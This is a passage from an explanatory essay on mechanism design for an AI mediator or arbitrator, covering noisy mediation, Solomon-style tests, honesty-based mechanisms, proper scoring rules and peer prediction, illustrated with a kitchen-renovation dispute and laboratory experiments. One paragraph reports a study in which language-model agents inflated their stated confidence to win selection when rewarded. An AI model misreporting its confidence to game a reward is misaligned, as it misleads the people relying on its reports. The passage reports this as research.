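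These comparisons cover only talks in which both sides speak once, at the same time. Longer exchanges might do better, although simulations with two rounds showed no improvement. The kind of secret matters more than the length of the exchange. Hörner and colleagues point out that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for confidential mediation when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. A mediator of this kind could help when one party hides an email that affects what both would get in court, but not when it hides its legal budget.

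### Noise as protection

Roger Myerson illustrated the value of noise with an example in which a sender can release a messenger pigeon that has a 50% chance of getting lost. When no pigeon arrives, the recipient can't tell whether the sender released one. A sender with something to hide can therefore keep the pigeon at home without being identified. If every pigeon arrived, keeping it at home would identify those senders, so they would release one too.

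Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, trace the same idea to surveys about drug use and tax evasion, where a private roll of a die determines which question a person answers, so a "yes" proves little about any individual. They also describe how noise helps in the Crawford–Sobel model, in which a contractor who wanted 12 units more than his cost could credibly say only "low" or "high". For almost every degree of conflict at which plain talk conveys anything, adding some amount of noise improves on the best that plain talk can do.

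Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, tested this with 456 students in Hong Kong, who played 60 rounds in pairs. One player, the sender, learned which of two equally likely situations, s or t, applied. The other, the receiver, chose an action that determined what both earned. In s, the sender wanted the receiver to recognise the situation, and earned 110 if that happened and 60 if the receiver played safe. In t, the sender wanted to hide the situation, and earned 130 if the receiver played safe, 80 if the receiver mistook it for s, and 10 if the receiver recognised it.

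When the parties talk directly, a sender in situation t does better by claiming s, so the receiver can learn nothing from the claim. The mediating program passed on every report of t unchanged but changed half of the reports of s into t. A receiver who saw "t" therefore still had a one-in-three chance of being in situation s, and did best by playing safe. A sender in situation t could then expect 130 by reporting honestly and 105 by lying.

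In the last ten rounds, senders in situation t reported it 75% of the time with the mediator and 12% of the time without. Earnings improved much less. Senders averaged 86 points with the mediator and 81 without, while receivers averaged 90 with and 86 without. Receivers could have averaged 95 by ignoring the messages and always playing safe. About a fifth of receivers behaved as if there were no mediator and treated a garbled "t" as true.

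The published version, *Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023), adds that mediation helped only when the wording available to the players fitted the mediator's rule. This matters for a program that writes prose, because if it blurs a report, its readers have to understand that the message could have come from either kind of party.

### Testing the mediator on people

Casella and colleagues ran the model of strong and weak parties in 12 sessions, each with 12 participants, mostly undergraduates in New York. Each player was strong with probability one half in six sessions and one third in the other six. Players changed opponents every round and could say they were strong, say they were weak, or stay silent.

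Each session began with ten rounds without messages, largely as practice. In 20 rounds of direct talk, players exchanged messages and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 units, or walked out. In another 20 rounds, they sent messages privately to a computer that followed the best rule, and the rule stayed on a screen at the front of the room. In 30 other rounds, participants took turns as the mediator. A human mediator earned 60 for an accepted recommendation, 20 for a rejected one and 40 for walking out, so giving up could sometimes be worthwhile.

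When only a third of players are strong, the best rule is harsher. The computer always walks out if both players claim strength, and it walks out in a quarter of the cases where the claims differ. A weak player who lies is more likely to meet a weak opponent and collect 70, so a bigger threat is needed to deter the lie. The rule doesn't hide either player's claim from the other, and in theory it settles 78% of disputes.

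| | Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | Disputes settled (half strong) | Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | Disputes settled (a third strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| Best case in theory, with mediator | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 78% |

The computer mediator made weak players about twice as honest, but it didn't produce more settlements. Strong players mostly told the truth under every procedure. Human mediators produced the fewest settlements, by a modest but statistically significant margin. The computer's settlement rate was lower than expected, while direct talk did not exceed expectations, since some simple equilibria of that game predict settlement rates of 59% and 44%.

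This is partly because the same rule has many equilibria. Even if everybody is honest, strong players may all refuse 50. A strong player who expects other strong players to refuse knows that accepting changes the outcome only against a weak opponent, against whom court is better.

Blurring is also fragile. If everybody is honest, a strong player with an offer of 50 is indifferent between accepting it and going to court. If one weak player in ten lies, court becomes worth 50.3 to the strong player, who should refuse every such offer if he or she cares only about money. If all strong players did so, settlements would fall from 87.5% to about 53%. In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the offers of 50. Lying by weak players also increased the number of cases in which the computer received two claims of strength and withdrew.

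When a third of players were strong, the rule had no blurring, so fragile blurring can't explain the shortfall. In that case, strong players often claimed to be weak and then refused what the computer recommended. They lost nothing by doing this, because they could win 70 in court from the same weak opponents who would have conceded 70 in mediation, but it prevented settlements. Under both versions, more than 90% of strong players and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% of what they could have earned by playing perfectly, but these small individual mistakes together caused a lot of conflict.

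Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that honesty and acceptance are clearly better than lying and refusing. When half of the parties are strong, the mediator could stop blurring and end mediation in 90% of the cases where both parties claim to be strong. A weak party would then average 40 by being honest and 37.5 by lying. A strong party would average 53.25, slightly more than in court. In theory this rule settles 77.5% of disputes, ten percentage points fewer than the best rule, but it still works when a few people lie. The pigeon-style experiment had a similar margin because its designers chose a noise level that gave receivers a clear reason to play safe, which may be why its results came closer to the theory.

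### Paying for honesty with information

A mediator can also reward an honest report by telling the party something useful in return. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies when this works. In its model, the parties still choose their own actions after the talks. They could be competing firms setting prices, each of which wants to charge more when the others do. The mediator collects private reports and sends private recommendations, but it can't offer money or threaten a breakdown.

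In this model, a firm's report affects its profit by changing how the other firms can be expected to behave and by determining how much the firm learns from the mediator's recommendation. This information is worth half the variance of the recommendation, ½σ², because a firm learns nothing from a recommendation that never changes. To keep firms honest, the mediator has to give more information to those whose reports lead their rivals to charge less.

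Whether the mediator can do so depends on what the firms are hiding. Suppose each firm's costs are known only to itself. A high-cost firm charges more but gains less when its rivals raise their prices, because it earns less on each extra sale. To get honest reports, the mediator would therefore have to match low-cost firms with higher rival prices. But firms will follow their recommendations only if high rival prices accompany high prices of their own, which would match high-cost firms with the higher rival prices instead. Dai and Merotto prove that no mediator can get any useful information out of such firms, however their costs are distributed.

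If the secret is demand for the firm's own product, the two requirements are compatible, because a firm with high demand charges more and also gains more when its rivals raise their prices. Communication is then possible if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. For example, if two firms have no production costs, and each unit added to a firm's price reduces its own sales by half a unit and raises its rival's by a quarter of a unit, the paper's formula requires the lowest possible demand to be less than a fifth of the average.

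A simple rule is enough in that case. Each firm reports high or low demand, and if all report low, the mediator sometimes announces it. A firm that admits to low demand can expect lower prices from its rivals, but it gets a chance to learn that their demand is low too. This fails when firms send public messages simultaneously, because each firm hears its rivals' reports regardless of what it reports.

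Every type of firm does at least as well with such a mediator as with no communication. But if sharing information can raise the firms' total profit, they always lose some of the possible gain because the mediator has to keep them honest. Customers take no part in the mediation, and competition regulators already worry about software that collects rivals' private data and recommends prices.

The model doesn't cover the division of a fixed sum, so it has little bearing on the escrow money. It is more relevant to a dispute between businesses that will keep competing afterwards. In such a dispute, a mediator may find that only some kinds of secrets are worth asking about, even with perfect confidentiality.

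### Defending the rule to the parties

When two strong parties would both accept 50, a mediator that follows the best rule for the kitchen dispute will toss a coin to decide whether to walk out and leave them with 35 each. If the contractor's lawyer asks why, the mediator can truthfully answer that walking out keeps weak parties honest in other cases, but few clients would be satisfied with that explanation.

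Human mediators also seem to dislike walking out. When half of the players were strong, the participants who acted as mediators walked out after two claims of strength only 36% of the time, while the best rule was to do so 50% of the time. They leaned even further towards settlement when a third of the players were strong and the best rule was to walk out every time. A mediator who advertises a high settlement rate has a further reason to keep talking. Yet Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks between the parties. Casella and colleagues think that professionals with a reputation to protect can make that commitment.

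A program can follow an unpopular rule more easily than a person can, provided its operator can prove that it does. The parties could read the rule and agree to it before they report anything. But the program can't stop them from talking to each other after it quits. Under the best rule, two honest parties can infer that both are strong if the program quits, so they have good reason to agree privately on a 50–50 split. If parties always did that, a weak party that claimed strength would average 56.25, compared with 43.75 for honesty, and the threat to quit would not deter lying. In the model, failed talks lead straight to conflict because either party can start it and each expects the other to do so. In a lawsuit, the parties usually have months to reconsider. The threat would be more credible just before a trial, or if most of the legal costs fell due as soon as mediation failed.

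A weak party will report honestly only if it trusts the mediator to keep the report confidential. Suppose the homeowner admits that her case is weak and the mediator lets this slip to a strong contractor. If he is then offered 50, he will refuse and win 70 in court, and she will get nothing. If she expects such a leak every time, reporting honestly gets her only 34.4 units on average. Under the best rule, a weak homeowner gets the same on average from honesty as from lying when reports stay confidential, so even a slight suspicion of a leak would make her lie.

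The mediator must also keep quiet when a strong party asks how the other side's case looks, because a hint does the same damage as a leak. Some institutions couldn't offer this secrecy. Hörner and colleagues note that the World Trade Organization's settlement procedure explicitly requires all communications among the disputants to be fully transparent.

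## Facts that both parties know

The contractor and the homeowner both know whether she asked for the change, and the mediator has to find out. Moore and Repullo (1988) studied problems of this kind. In one of their examples, a manager designs an incentive scheme for a team whose members all know working conditions that the manager can't observe. Learning a shared fact should be easier than learning one party's private fallback, because the mediator can ask both sides and compare their answers, although two people who know the truth can also anticipate each other's lies.

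### Solomon's problem

In the biblical story, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon calls for a sword to cut it in half. One woman begs him to give the baby to the other instead. The other accepts the division, and Solomon gives the baby to the woman who begged.

Solomon's test worked because the false claimant gave a foolish answer. If she had thought ahead, she too would have begged Solomon to spare the child, leaving him with two identical answers. His threat to use the sword was also a bluff, and an AI mediator that publishes its rule in advance can't rely on bluffing.

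In 1989, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Albert Ma published a rule that works even if both claimants think ahead. It assumes that the true mother would pay more for the child than the impostor would (say, up to 100 rather than up to 60), and that the king knows a price between the two amounts.

1. The king asks one woman, Anna, whether the child is hers. If she says no, the other woman, Bess, gets the child and nobody pays.
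2. If Anna says yes, the king asks Bess. If Bess agrees that the child is Anna's, Anna gets the child and nobody pays.
3. If Bess claims the child too, she gets it but pays 80, and Anna pays a fine of 5.

If Anna is the mother, Bess won't pay 80 for something worth 60 to her. She concedes, so Anna can safely claim the child. If Bess is the mother, she will pay the 80 if she has to. Anna can foresee this, so she admits the truth, because a false claim would only get her fined. In both cases the mother gets the child and nobody pays anything.

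The rule identifies the woman who would pay more, so a rich impostor who wanted the child badly enough could win. In a divorce, willingness to pay may be a reasonable way to tell which spouse inherited a clock from a grandmother. But it can't show who deserves the 100 units in escrow, because a unit of money is worth the same to both parties, regardless of who is in the right.

### Fining both sides when they disagree

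In the earlier example, the arbitrator's rule gave the contractor 70 and the homeowner 30 if both said she had requested the change, 40 and 60 if both denied it, and 20 each if they contradicted each other. That rule could still lead both to deny a request she had really made.

The homeowner can try to bring about that shared denial by telling the contractor beforehand that she will deny the request whatever he does. If he believes her, he does better to go along with the lie, so the penalty that the arbitrator introduced to deter her also puts pressure on him.

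With these payoffs, the contractor gives in if he thinks the chance that she will deny the request is above 71%. She lies and denies it if she thinks the chance that he will give in is above 20%. If a contradiction cost each of them 100 units instead of leaving each with 20, his threshold would fall to 55% and hers would rise to 45%. A harsher penalty therefore makes the liar more cautious, but it also makes the honest party quicker to back down.

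Larger groups can get stuck in a similar way. *Market tallies* (2026) analyses a trading rule that cancels all trade when the traders' reports fail a consistency check. It proves that some sets of inconsistent reports are stable, because no single trader can make them pass by changing one report.

If the parties care only about money, no schedule of fines can solve the escrow dispute. Each party ranks the possible payments the same way whether or not she asked for the change, so any pair of answers that is stable when she did ask is also stable when she didn't. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) gives the same kind of example, in which the right payment from a defendant to a plaintiff depends on the damage but neither side's preferences do. The arbitrator needs either something whose value to a party depends on the truth or a party who cares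 about more than money.

### A challenge and a test choice

Moore and Repullo's mechanism uses a choice that a party would make differently depending on the truth. Suppose the dispute is over a stone worktop that the contractor fitted instead of the wooden one in the plan. The worktop is worth 70 to the homeowner if she asked for stone, and 20 if the contractor fitted it on his own initiative. They have agreed that she should pay half its value, which is either 35 or 10. This payment is separate from the escrow money. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested the mechanism with these amounts, using a buyer and a seller.

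1. **Announcement.** The homeowner states whether she asked for the worktop.
2. **Challenge.** The contractor either accepts her answer, in which case she pays 35 or 10, or challenges it.
3. **Fine.** If he challenges, she immediately pays 25 to a third party.
4. **Test choice.** The arbitrator offers her the worktop at a new price, which is 25 if she denied asking and 75 if she admitted it. If she buys, the contractor receives the price and her fine. If she refuses, he pays a fine of 25 too, and the arbitrator has the worktop scrapped.

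| What happens | Her gain if she asked | Her gain if she didn't | Contractor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She admits asking, no challenge | 35 | −15 | 35 |
| She denies asking, no challenge | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| She denies, he challenges, she buys at 25 | 20 | −30 | 50 |
| She denies, he challenges, she refuses | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| She admits, he challenges, she refuses at 75 | −25 | −25 | −25 |

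The reasoning works backwards from the test choice. Suppose she asked for the worktop and denies it. If he challenges her, buying leaves her with 20 and refusing costs her 25, so she buys. He therefore gets 50 by challenging and 10 by keeping quiet, so he challenges. She ends up with 20 by lying, when she would have earned 35 by telling the truth.

If she didn't ask and says so, she would refuse the offer after a challenge, because buying would cost her 30 in total. The challenge would then cost him 25, so he accepts her answer. He also has no reason to challenge an admission, since she would never pay 75 for a worktop worth at most 70. When both parties reason this way, she reports honestly and nobody pays a fine.

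The test choice reveals whether she likes stone, which isn't quite the same as whether she asked for it. A homeowner who never requested the worktop but came to like it would buy it for 25, and the arbitrator would treat her honest denial as a lie. The mechanism suits facts that have a lasting effect on what a person wants, but many disputed facts have no such effect.

### Why people lied anyway

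Aghion and colleagues ran this mechanism with 348 students in Melbourne. Each buyer faced a new seller in every round, and a computer acted as arbitrator. In ten of the 20 rounds, both players knew for certain whether the good was worth 70 or 20.

The later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93% of lies and only about 4% of honest announcements of a high value. Buyers caught lying accepted the offer more than 90% of the time. Yet buyers with a high-value good still lied in 31% of cases. The rate fell with experience but levelled off at around a quarter.

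Many buyers lied because they didn't trust the seller not to challenge an honest answer. An unjustified challenge costs an honest buyer 25, while a buyer who lies gets at least 20. If the chance of an unjustified challenge is above 25%, even a buyer who is sure that the seller will challenge a lie does better by lying.

The researchers measured these fears in a follow-up with 90 people, in which buyers earned money for stating their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge to an honest announcement at 30%, when it was actually 9%. They put the chance of a challenge to a lie at 59%, when it was actually 85%. With those average beliefs, honesty would seem to be worth about 17 units, and lying would seem to be worth about 37. At the true rates, honesty was worth about 30 units and lying was worth 26.

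Experience didn't correct the mistake, because a buyer who always lies never finds out what happens to honest buyers. About a quarter of buyers in the follow-up lied almost every time, and they told 64% of the lies. Even after 30 or 40 rounds, the overall rate of lying was close to 40%.

In 73% of the cases in which buyers told the truth, their stated beliefs implied that they would have earned more by lying. Since they did not believe the mechanism made honesty more profitable, they were presumably honest because they preferred to be.

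To check that fear caused the lies, Aghion and colleagues ran further sessions in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of a high value. Lying fell to 7% among players who had already practised for ten rounds. In the worktop dispute, an arbitrator could similarly bar the contractor from challenging a homeowner who admits that she asked, since he would have no honest reason to challenge her. The restriction works only if one party's announcement is enough, and more complicated disputes may need truthful announcements from both.

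Lying increased when players' knowledge was slightly imperfect. In some rounds, each player drew a private clue about the good's value. Lying after a high clue rose to 46% when clues were right 95% of the time, and to 52% when they were right 90% of the time. Clues that were right 99% of the time led to about as much lying as the 95% ones. With the 90% clues, 27% of experienced buyers still lied even when challenges to high announcements were barred.

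In theory, sellers can profit by challenging honest buyers when the clues can be wrong, so buyers have no reason to expect that honesty will protect them. Suppose a buyer draws a low clue and honestly announces a low value, and the seller challenges her. If she thinks both players are honest, she infers that the seller drew a high clue. Either clue could be the wrong one, so she now values the good at 45 on average and buys it for 25. In the experiment, sellers with a low clue challenged about a fifth of low announcements when the clues could be wrong, compared with 5% when everybody knew the value.

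*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a general theorem behind this weakness. The theorem concerns rules that lack a property called Maskin monotonicity. Roughly, a rule has this property if, whenever a change in the facts changes the right outcome, it also changes how somebody ranks the old outcome against some alternative. If a rule lacks this property, any mechanism that implements it when the parties share perfect knowledge acquires bad equilibria as soon as that knowledge is even very slightly imperfect.

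Anger could make real disputes harder to resolve than those in the experiment. Aghion and colleagues deliberately made revenge expensive, so that a buyer caught lying had to give up 45 units to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents per dollar of damage. People would pay between 17 and 46 cents, according to estimates from an earlier experiment on a related mechanism. A homeowner who already despises her contractor might well pay more. If he expects her to refuse the offer out of spite, he won't challenge her lie.

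Erlei and Ross (2014) tested a simplified mechanism from the same family on a hold-up problem, in which one party has to invest before the other agrees to pay for the benefit. The mechanism did not solve the problem and worked no better than having no mechanism.

### Reporting at the same time

In the Moore–Repullo mechanism, the homeowner reports first, and the contractor can then challenge her report. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) develops a two-stage alternative called the simultaneous report mechanism. The worktop dispute shows how a simple rule of this kind can work.

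The client and the contractor each privately tell the arbitrator whether the client asked for the worktop. If their answers match, she pays 35 if they say she asked and 10 if they say she didn't. If their answers conflict, she pays a fine of 40 and then chooses between keeping the worktop for 45 and having the contractor take it away. The arbitrator treats keeping it as a sign that she asked. If her choice supports the contractor's answer, he receives her fine. If it doesn't, he also pays 40, and both fines go to charity.

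The contractor now does best by telling the truth whatever she reports:

- Suppose she did ask. If she admits it, he gets 35 by agreeing and only 5 by contradicting her, because she keeps the worktop and he has to pay the fine. If she denies it, he gets 85 by telling the truth and 10 by joining in the lie.
- Suppose she didn't ask. If she says so, he gets 10 by agreeing and loses 40 by contradicting her. If she wrongly says that she asked, he gets 40 by correcting her and 35 by agreeing.

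The homeowner can work this out and expect an honest answer from him. If she asked, she gains 35 by admitting it and would lose 15 by denying it. If she didn't, she gains 10 by telling the truth and would lose 40 by falsely saying she did. She would prefer a false denial only if she thought he was at least 40% likely to lie against his own interest. A conflict between their answers also doesn't make her doubt the value of the worktop, as long as she knows how much she likes it.

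Chen and colleagues proved that their mechanisms withstand slight uncertainty about the facts and many ways of reasoning about the other party. In their experiments, the simultaneous report mechanism did well at producing honest reports with both complete and incomplete information. It beat various earlier mechanisms on truth-telling and efficiency, and it led to efficient investment in a hold-up problem where both sides had to invest. Participants were also willing to use it when they had the choice, which is encouraging for voluntary mediation, where people can decline a procedure that frightens them.

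### A slight preference for honesty

An arbitrator still can't use a test choice to decide who gets the escrow money, because each party values money the same whatever the truth is. Kartik and colleagues solve this by assuming that at least one party prefers, even slightly, an honest answer to a dishonest one when both bring them the same outcome. The die-rolling experiments suggest that most people's aversion to lying is much stronger than this assumption requires.

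The arbitrator divides the money according to the homeowner's answer alone. If she admits that she asked for the change, the contractor gets 70 and she gets 30. If she denies it, he gets 40 and she gets 60. The contractor answers the same question, but his answer has no effect on his own share. It only determines whether she pays a fine of 40, which goes to charity, for giving an answer that differs from his. This is what each receives if she did ask, with ε standing for the contractor's small satisfaction in telling the truth:

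| | Contractor confirms the request | Contractor denies the request |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner admits it | He gets 70 + ε, she gets 30 | He gets 70, she loses 10 |
| Homeowner denies it | He gets 40 + ε, she gets 20 | He gets 40, she gets 60 |

The argument takes two rounds. In the first, the contractor gets the same money from either answer, whatever the homeowner reports, so even a tiny ε makes the truth strictly better for him. In the second, the homeowner knows this, so she can rule out the right-hand column. She gets 30 by admitting the request and 20 by denying it, so she admits it. If she hadn't made the request, he would truthfully say so, and she would get 60 by agreeing with him.

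This reasoning rules out every shared lie. The homeowner only has to trust the contractor not to choose an answer that is worse for him in every case, so she doesn't need to guess which of several equilibria he has in mind. Kartik and colleagues show that the result also holds when the parties' information is slightly incomplete, unlike that of the Moore–Repullo mechanism.

The general condition, called separable punishment, is that for every outcome the rule might choose, the arbitrator has an alternative that is worse for one party than the right outcome and leaves the other exactly as well off. Fines make this easy if they are large enough and don't go to the other party. With them, the arbitrator can obtain the truth about any fact that both parties know, even one that doesn't affect anyone's preferences. If both parties slightly prefer honesty, the arbitrator can choose either as the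 one to fine.

Fining everybody is riskier even when everybody prefers honesty. An earlier draft, *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012), shows this with three people who report which of three situations is true. The rule follows any two reports that match and heavily fines all three people if no two do. Suppose the first situation is the true one and everyone likes the outcomes for the other two equally. One person reports the second situation, and the others choose at random between the second and the third. Anyone who switches to the truth risks a three-way disagreement and a heavy fine, so they all keep lying. (Paying many witnesses for agreement runs into related problems, which come up later.)

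The wording of a question can strengthen the preference for honesty. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) had pairs of participants play workers, each of whom knew privately whether they were a beginner or an expert. A third person, the employer, earned more when the mechanism identified the workers correctly. A beginner who claimed to be an expert did not change their own pay, whatever the partner reported, but raised the partner's pay from 2 to 4. Two beginners who both lied therefore earned 4 each instead of 2. Brown and colleagues show that every mechanism that reliably achieves the employer's aim in this situation also lets the workers gain by both lying.

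Some participants had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", while others typed only "Option A" or "Option B" for the same choices. Typing the explicit statement made participants more honest and raised the third person's earnings. Adding an option to decline to answer, which made the joint lie riskier, had a smaller effect. An AI mediator that relies on the contractor's conscience should therefore have him write out "She asked me for the change" instead of ticking a box.

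### Fines, side deals and memory

The fine in the escrow dispute has to exceed the 30 units that the homeowner would gain from a successful lie. An arbitrator could take it from the 60 units that her denial would otherwise bring her, so she wouldn't need other funds. A mediator needs the homeowner's agreement, and if her fallback is 35, she won't join a process that gives her 30 for telling the truth. If the contractor's fallback is 45, the mediator could give the contractor 62 if the homeowner asked and 48 if she didn't, which leaves both sides better off than in court. A lie would then gain her only 14 units, and a fine of 15 would deter it. But she would have to authorise the fine in advance, because she could otherwise walk out when it fell due.

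The honesty mechanism also assumes that the contractor doesn't care what happens to the homeowner. By contradicting an honest answer, he can make her lose 40 units while losing nothing himself except the small value he places on honesty. If he would pay even one cent to take a dollar from her, hurting her is worth 0.4 units to him, which outweighs any smaller preference for honesty. Estimates of what people will pay for revenge are far higher, although they come from people who had just faced a challenge. A tiny preference for honesty therefore won't be enough in a bitter dispute.

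His indifference also makes it easy for him to demand money for his answer. He could tell her privately that he will contradict her unless she pays him 20 units. Carrying out the threat would cost him nothing, and paying him would cost her less than the fine.

Side deals threaten the worktop mechanism as well. If the homeowner refuses the test offer, the arbitrator has to scrap a worktop worth 70 to her and nothing to anybody else. The parties would rather leave it where it is and agree on a price between themselves. Suppose she lies, he challenges her, and she refuses to pay 25 because she expects to get the worktop from him for 10 afterwards. After her fine she has 35, more than the 20 she would have had by accepting the offer. He loses 15. If he foresees this, he won't challenge her, and her lie earns her 60.

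Telling the same lie about the escrow money can't increase the parties' combined share, which is 100 either way. But they can both gain from a lie when somebody else pays. If an insurer covers damage from burst pipes but not from bad workmanship, the contractor and the homeowner are both better off blaming a pipe, and comparing their accounts won't expose the lie. The arbitrator would need a report from somebody whose interests differ from theirs.

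All of these mechanisms also depend on the parties remembering the same thing. Suppose the homeowner was equally likely to have asked or not, and each party independently remembers correctly 90% of the time. Two honest accounts will then match in 82% of cases. Under the honesty mechanism, a homeowner who remembers asking gets an average of 30 units minus 18% of the fine if she admits it, and 60 units minus 82% of the fine if she denies it. The fine now has to exceed about 47 units for honesty to be the better choice, and honest homeowners will lose an average of more than 8 units to fines they don't deserve.

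If each party remembers correctly only 80% of the time, the fine has to exceed 83 units, which is more than the homeowner could receive from the escrow account under either answer. The average cost to an honest homeowner rises to about 27 units. Real memories may be worse, because people often remember a conversation in the way that suits them, so the two sides err in opposite directions.

Holden and colleagues extend their result to some cases of incomplete information, but only if anything one party knows could also be learned by pooling what the others know. Two people with different memories of a private conversation don't meet that condition. The mechanisms are therefore safer for facts that neither party could plausibly misremember, such as whether the contractor ever turned up, than for the details of a conversation about the worktop.

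## Scoring reports against outcomes and other reports

Some disputed facts become known after the parties have reported them. Suppose the homeowner suspects that the contractor laid her kitchen floor over damp concrete. If he did, the floor will warp by spring, but an arbitrator has to divide the 100 units in escrow now. The arbitrator can ask the contractor how likely the floor is to stay flat, then pay him in spring according to how accurate his forecast was.

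A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the statement is honest. The quadratic rule is a standard example. If the contractor states a probability r, it pays him

a × [1 − (r − y)²],

where y is 1 if the floor stays flat and 0 if it warps, and a sets the size of the payment. If he really believes that the probability is p, he expects an average squared error of

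p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on his belief, so his report can't change it. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. He therefore does best by reporting honestly, and he loses ad² on average if he misstates his belief by d.

The outcome of the event that a party forecasts must become known whether or not the parties settle. The court's verdict doesn't qualify, because if the mediation succeeds, there will be no verdict to score the forecast against.

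### A stake in the verdict

The proof assumes that the contractor cares only about his score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who also care about the decision that follows. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony outdoors, and the forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. A party to a dispute has a much larger stake in the decision than this forecaster does.

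Suppose the arbitrator awards the contractor 100r units of the escrow money, so that he gains at a rate of B = 100 as his stated probability rises from 0 to 1. Apart from a constant, his average total is

Br − a(r − p)².

Raising r slightly earns him B per unit and costs him 2a(r − p) per unit. He stops where the two are equal, which gives an exaggeration of

r − p = B/(2a).

With a = 500, he exaggerates by 0.1. If he believes the floor has a 60% chance of staying flat, he says 70%, gains 10 units of escrow money and loses 5 units of score.

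A larger score shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because a very small exaggeration barely lowers the expected score. Reducing it to one percentage point takes a = 5,000. An honest contractor who was 90% sure of his floor would then receive 4,000 units more if it stayed flat than if it warped, although the dispute is over 100 units.

If the arbitrator knew B, it could subtract 10 percentage points from every stated probability and recover the true belief, except near 100%. Correcting the fallbacks set off another round of inflation, but this correction doesn't, because subtracting a constant leaves the reward for each further point unchanged. But a contractor who dislikes lying and truthfully says 60% would be treated as if he believed 50%.

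Scoring deters exaggeration much less when the verdict is all-or-nothing. Suppose the contractor gets all 100 units if he states at least 70%, and nothing otherwise. With a = 500, he gains by exaggerating whenever 500d² is less than 100, so he would exaggerate by up to about 45 percentage points. He would say 70% if he believed the chance was anywhere between about 25% and 70%. An arbitrator that scores forecasts should therefore let the award rise gradually with the stated probability.

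*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of cutoff on language models. Six agents each found material for a query and stated how confident they were that it was relevant, and a program selected the two most confident. When selection brought a reward, the agents' stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the cutoff did so. Adding a quadratic score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

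Boutilier proved that a payment makes honesty the best choice if and only if it amounts to a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision. Zhou and colleagues tried this with agents that had a tool for calculating the payoff from each possible report. Under the quadratic score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1% when the payment subtracted the stake.

The subtraction takes a small amount from the forecaster's fee, but the contractor's stake is the award itself, so an arbitrator that gave him 100r units and then deducted 100r would leave him with no payment for his work. Boutilier recommends experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, or whose stakes are small. He also shows that if the decision-maker knows the stake only to within some margin, an expert can gain up to twice that margin by misreporting. Even small errors can matter near a cutoff. When Zhou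 and colleagues misstated the stake by 5% in a simulation, simple subtraction produced the same selection as honest reports only about 15% of the time.

### When nobody will ever learn the truth

If the homeowner rips the floor out before spring, the arbitrator will have no outcome to score reports against, but it may still be able to ask several people who saw the floor. Peer prediction pays each of them according to how well their report predicts somebody else's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the basic mechanism in 2005, and *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

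Suppose two tilers inspect the floor separately, and each finds it either damp or dry. The two findings are equally common, and the tilers agree 80% of the time. The arbitrator therefore forecasts an 80% chance that the second tiler will report "damp" if the first reports "damp", and a 20% chance if the first reports "dry". The arbitrator then scores this forecast with the quadratic rule, with a = 10, using the second tiler's report as the outcome. The table shows what a tiler who found the floor dry can expect.

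| His report | If the other tiler is honest | If the other always says "damp" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| "Damp" | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Honesty is the better choice if he expects the other tiler to be honest. But if he expects the other to say "damp" regardless, he should say it too. Always saying "damp" is therefore also an equilibrium, and each of them earns more from it than from honesty, although the arbitrator learns nothing from their reports.

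People can find such equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the first experimental test, from 2014, in which participants recruited online saw what each combination of reports would pay. They quickly began to coordinate on false reports that earned more than honest ones. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that participants in earlier research reported honestly more often when they received a fixed payment than under peer prediction. It adds that reporting took them little effort and that nobody had told them about the honest equilibrium.

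*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies a simpler rule that pays people when their answers match. Each person sees a finely graded signal, such as a moisture reading, but can report only "high" or "low". If people keep adjusting the reading at which they switch to "high", they generally drift, without planning to, towards an equilibrium in which everyone always gives the same answer, whatever their reading.

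The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, makes empty agreement less attractive. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the share the group predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the group predicts that half will say "damp" and 90% do. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) calculates that in a case with these proportions, the common answer scores log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, and the rare one scores about −1.61.

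Honest answers earn more because people take their own findings as evidence of what others found. A tiler who found damp expects "damp" to be a more common answer than the group as a whole will predict. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that they will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so everyone earns zero. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) gets a similar result for a market in which the traders' own later reports replace an observed outcome. Traders can still agree on uninformative reports in equilibrium, but everyone after the first trader then earns nothing.

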